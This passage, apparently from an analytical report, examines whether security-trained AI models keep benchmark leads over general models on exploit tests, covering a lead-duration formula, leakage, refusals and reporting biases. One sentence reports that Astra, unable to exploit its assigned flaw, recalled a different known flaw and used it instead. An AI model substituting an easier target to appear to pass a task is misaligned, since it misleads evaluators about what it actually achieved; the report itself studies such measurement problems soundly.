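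Whether this works depends on how fast the developer can get a good base. Suppose security training adds g points, the best general models improve by r points a month, and the specialist's base is L months behind them when it comes out. The specialist leads at release only if

g > rL,

and if progress is smooth, it keeps the lead for about g/r − L months.

The ExploitGym score rose 12.1 points in the 56 days between Sol and Astra, or about 6.5 points a month. At that rate, GPT-6 Cyber's gain of 6.1 points equals a little less than one month of general progress. But general models improve in jumps, with each release, so a specialist can keep its lead until a new one appears. GPT-6 Cyber came out two months after Astra and still led, because no stronger general model had a published score on the test.

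An independent developer who builds on an open-weight model starts further behind. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, matched closed models from four months earlier on short cyber tasks. If the same lag held on ExploitGym, a specialist built on GLM-5.2 would need to gain about 26 points to match current closed models, more than any of OpenAI's variants gained. This estimate is based on a single jump between two models, and r could be much lower in a period of slower progress.

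Training can still produce large gains. xOffense's training raised its base model's score on AutoPenBench from 10 to 24 of 33 tasks, a gain of 42 percentage points. Gains of that size are probably easier to get on teaching exercises with a base model that has had little security training than on hard exploits with one that is already good at them.

Rebuilding a specialist can also take little work. CTF-Dojo's training set had only 486 transcripts, and a developer could reuse them to train a new open-weight model within days of its release. That would shorten the developer's delay but wouldn't narrow the gap between open-weight models and the frontier.

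### Biases in the count

The largest problem is that four of the six specialists that led have no later general-model score on the same test, and two retests are far too few to estimate a rate. The missing retests probably make specialists' leads look more durable than they are. A general model's maker has little reason to run an academic benchmark from 2025, and a specialist's maker has little reason to publish a new comparison it expects to lose.

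Unpublished failures skew the count in the same direction, because a company that finds its security model worse than a general one can drop it without publishing the result. Makers do publish some losing results, since the count includes 12 specialists that never led, but they often present them as gains over the base model. The count leaves out models from group tests of flaw detection, including seven small security-trained models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested, which would also have been classed as "never led".

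Changes in the test set-up, such as OpenAI's new version of ExploitGym, can shift results in either direction. For Astra's launch, OpenAI also removed that test's six-hour limit for both Astra and Sol, but says this made little difference. Limits mattered more on the new version of ExploitBench, where Sol scored 5.5% with at most 300 turns and 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits. Astra's 39.0% is about seven times the lower score and 3.4 times the higher one.

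Leaked answers favor the later model, because more solutions are public by the time its developer collects training data. All of CyberGym's flaws were public by April 21, 2025. Wang and colleagues found no strong sign of leakage in their original tests, but that doesn't rule it out for models trained a year later. Socket describes an example from ExploitBench in which Astra failed to exploit its assigned flaw, then recalled a different known flaw and used that instead.

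Leaks can't explain all of Astra's progress, however. OpenAI built the new ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still scored 39.0% against 11.5% for Sol's better run. Astra also far outscored Sol in Irregular's tests on real systems.

Refusals bias the count toward specialists, because a general model can't overtake a specialist on a task it refuses. Anthropic's safeguards kept Claude Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8 out of the test that SuperIntel's model led, and it might not have led if they had been included.
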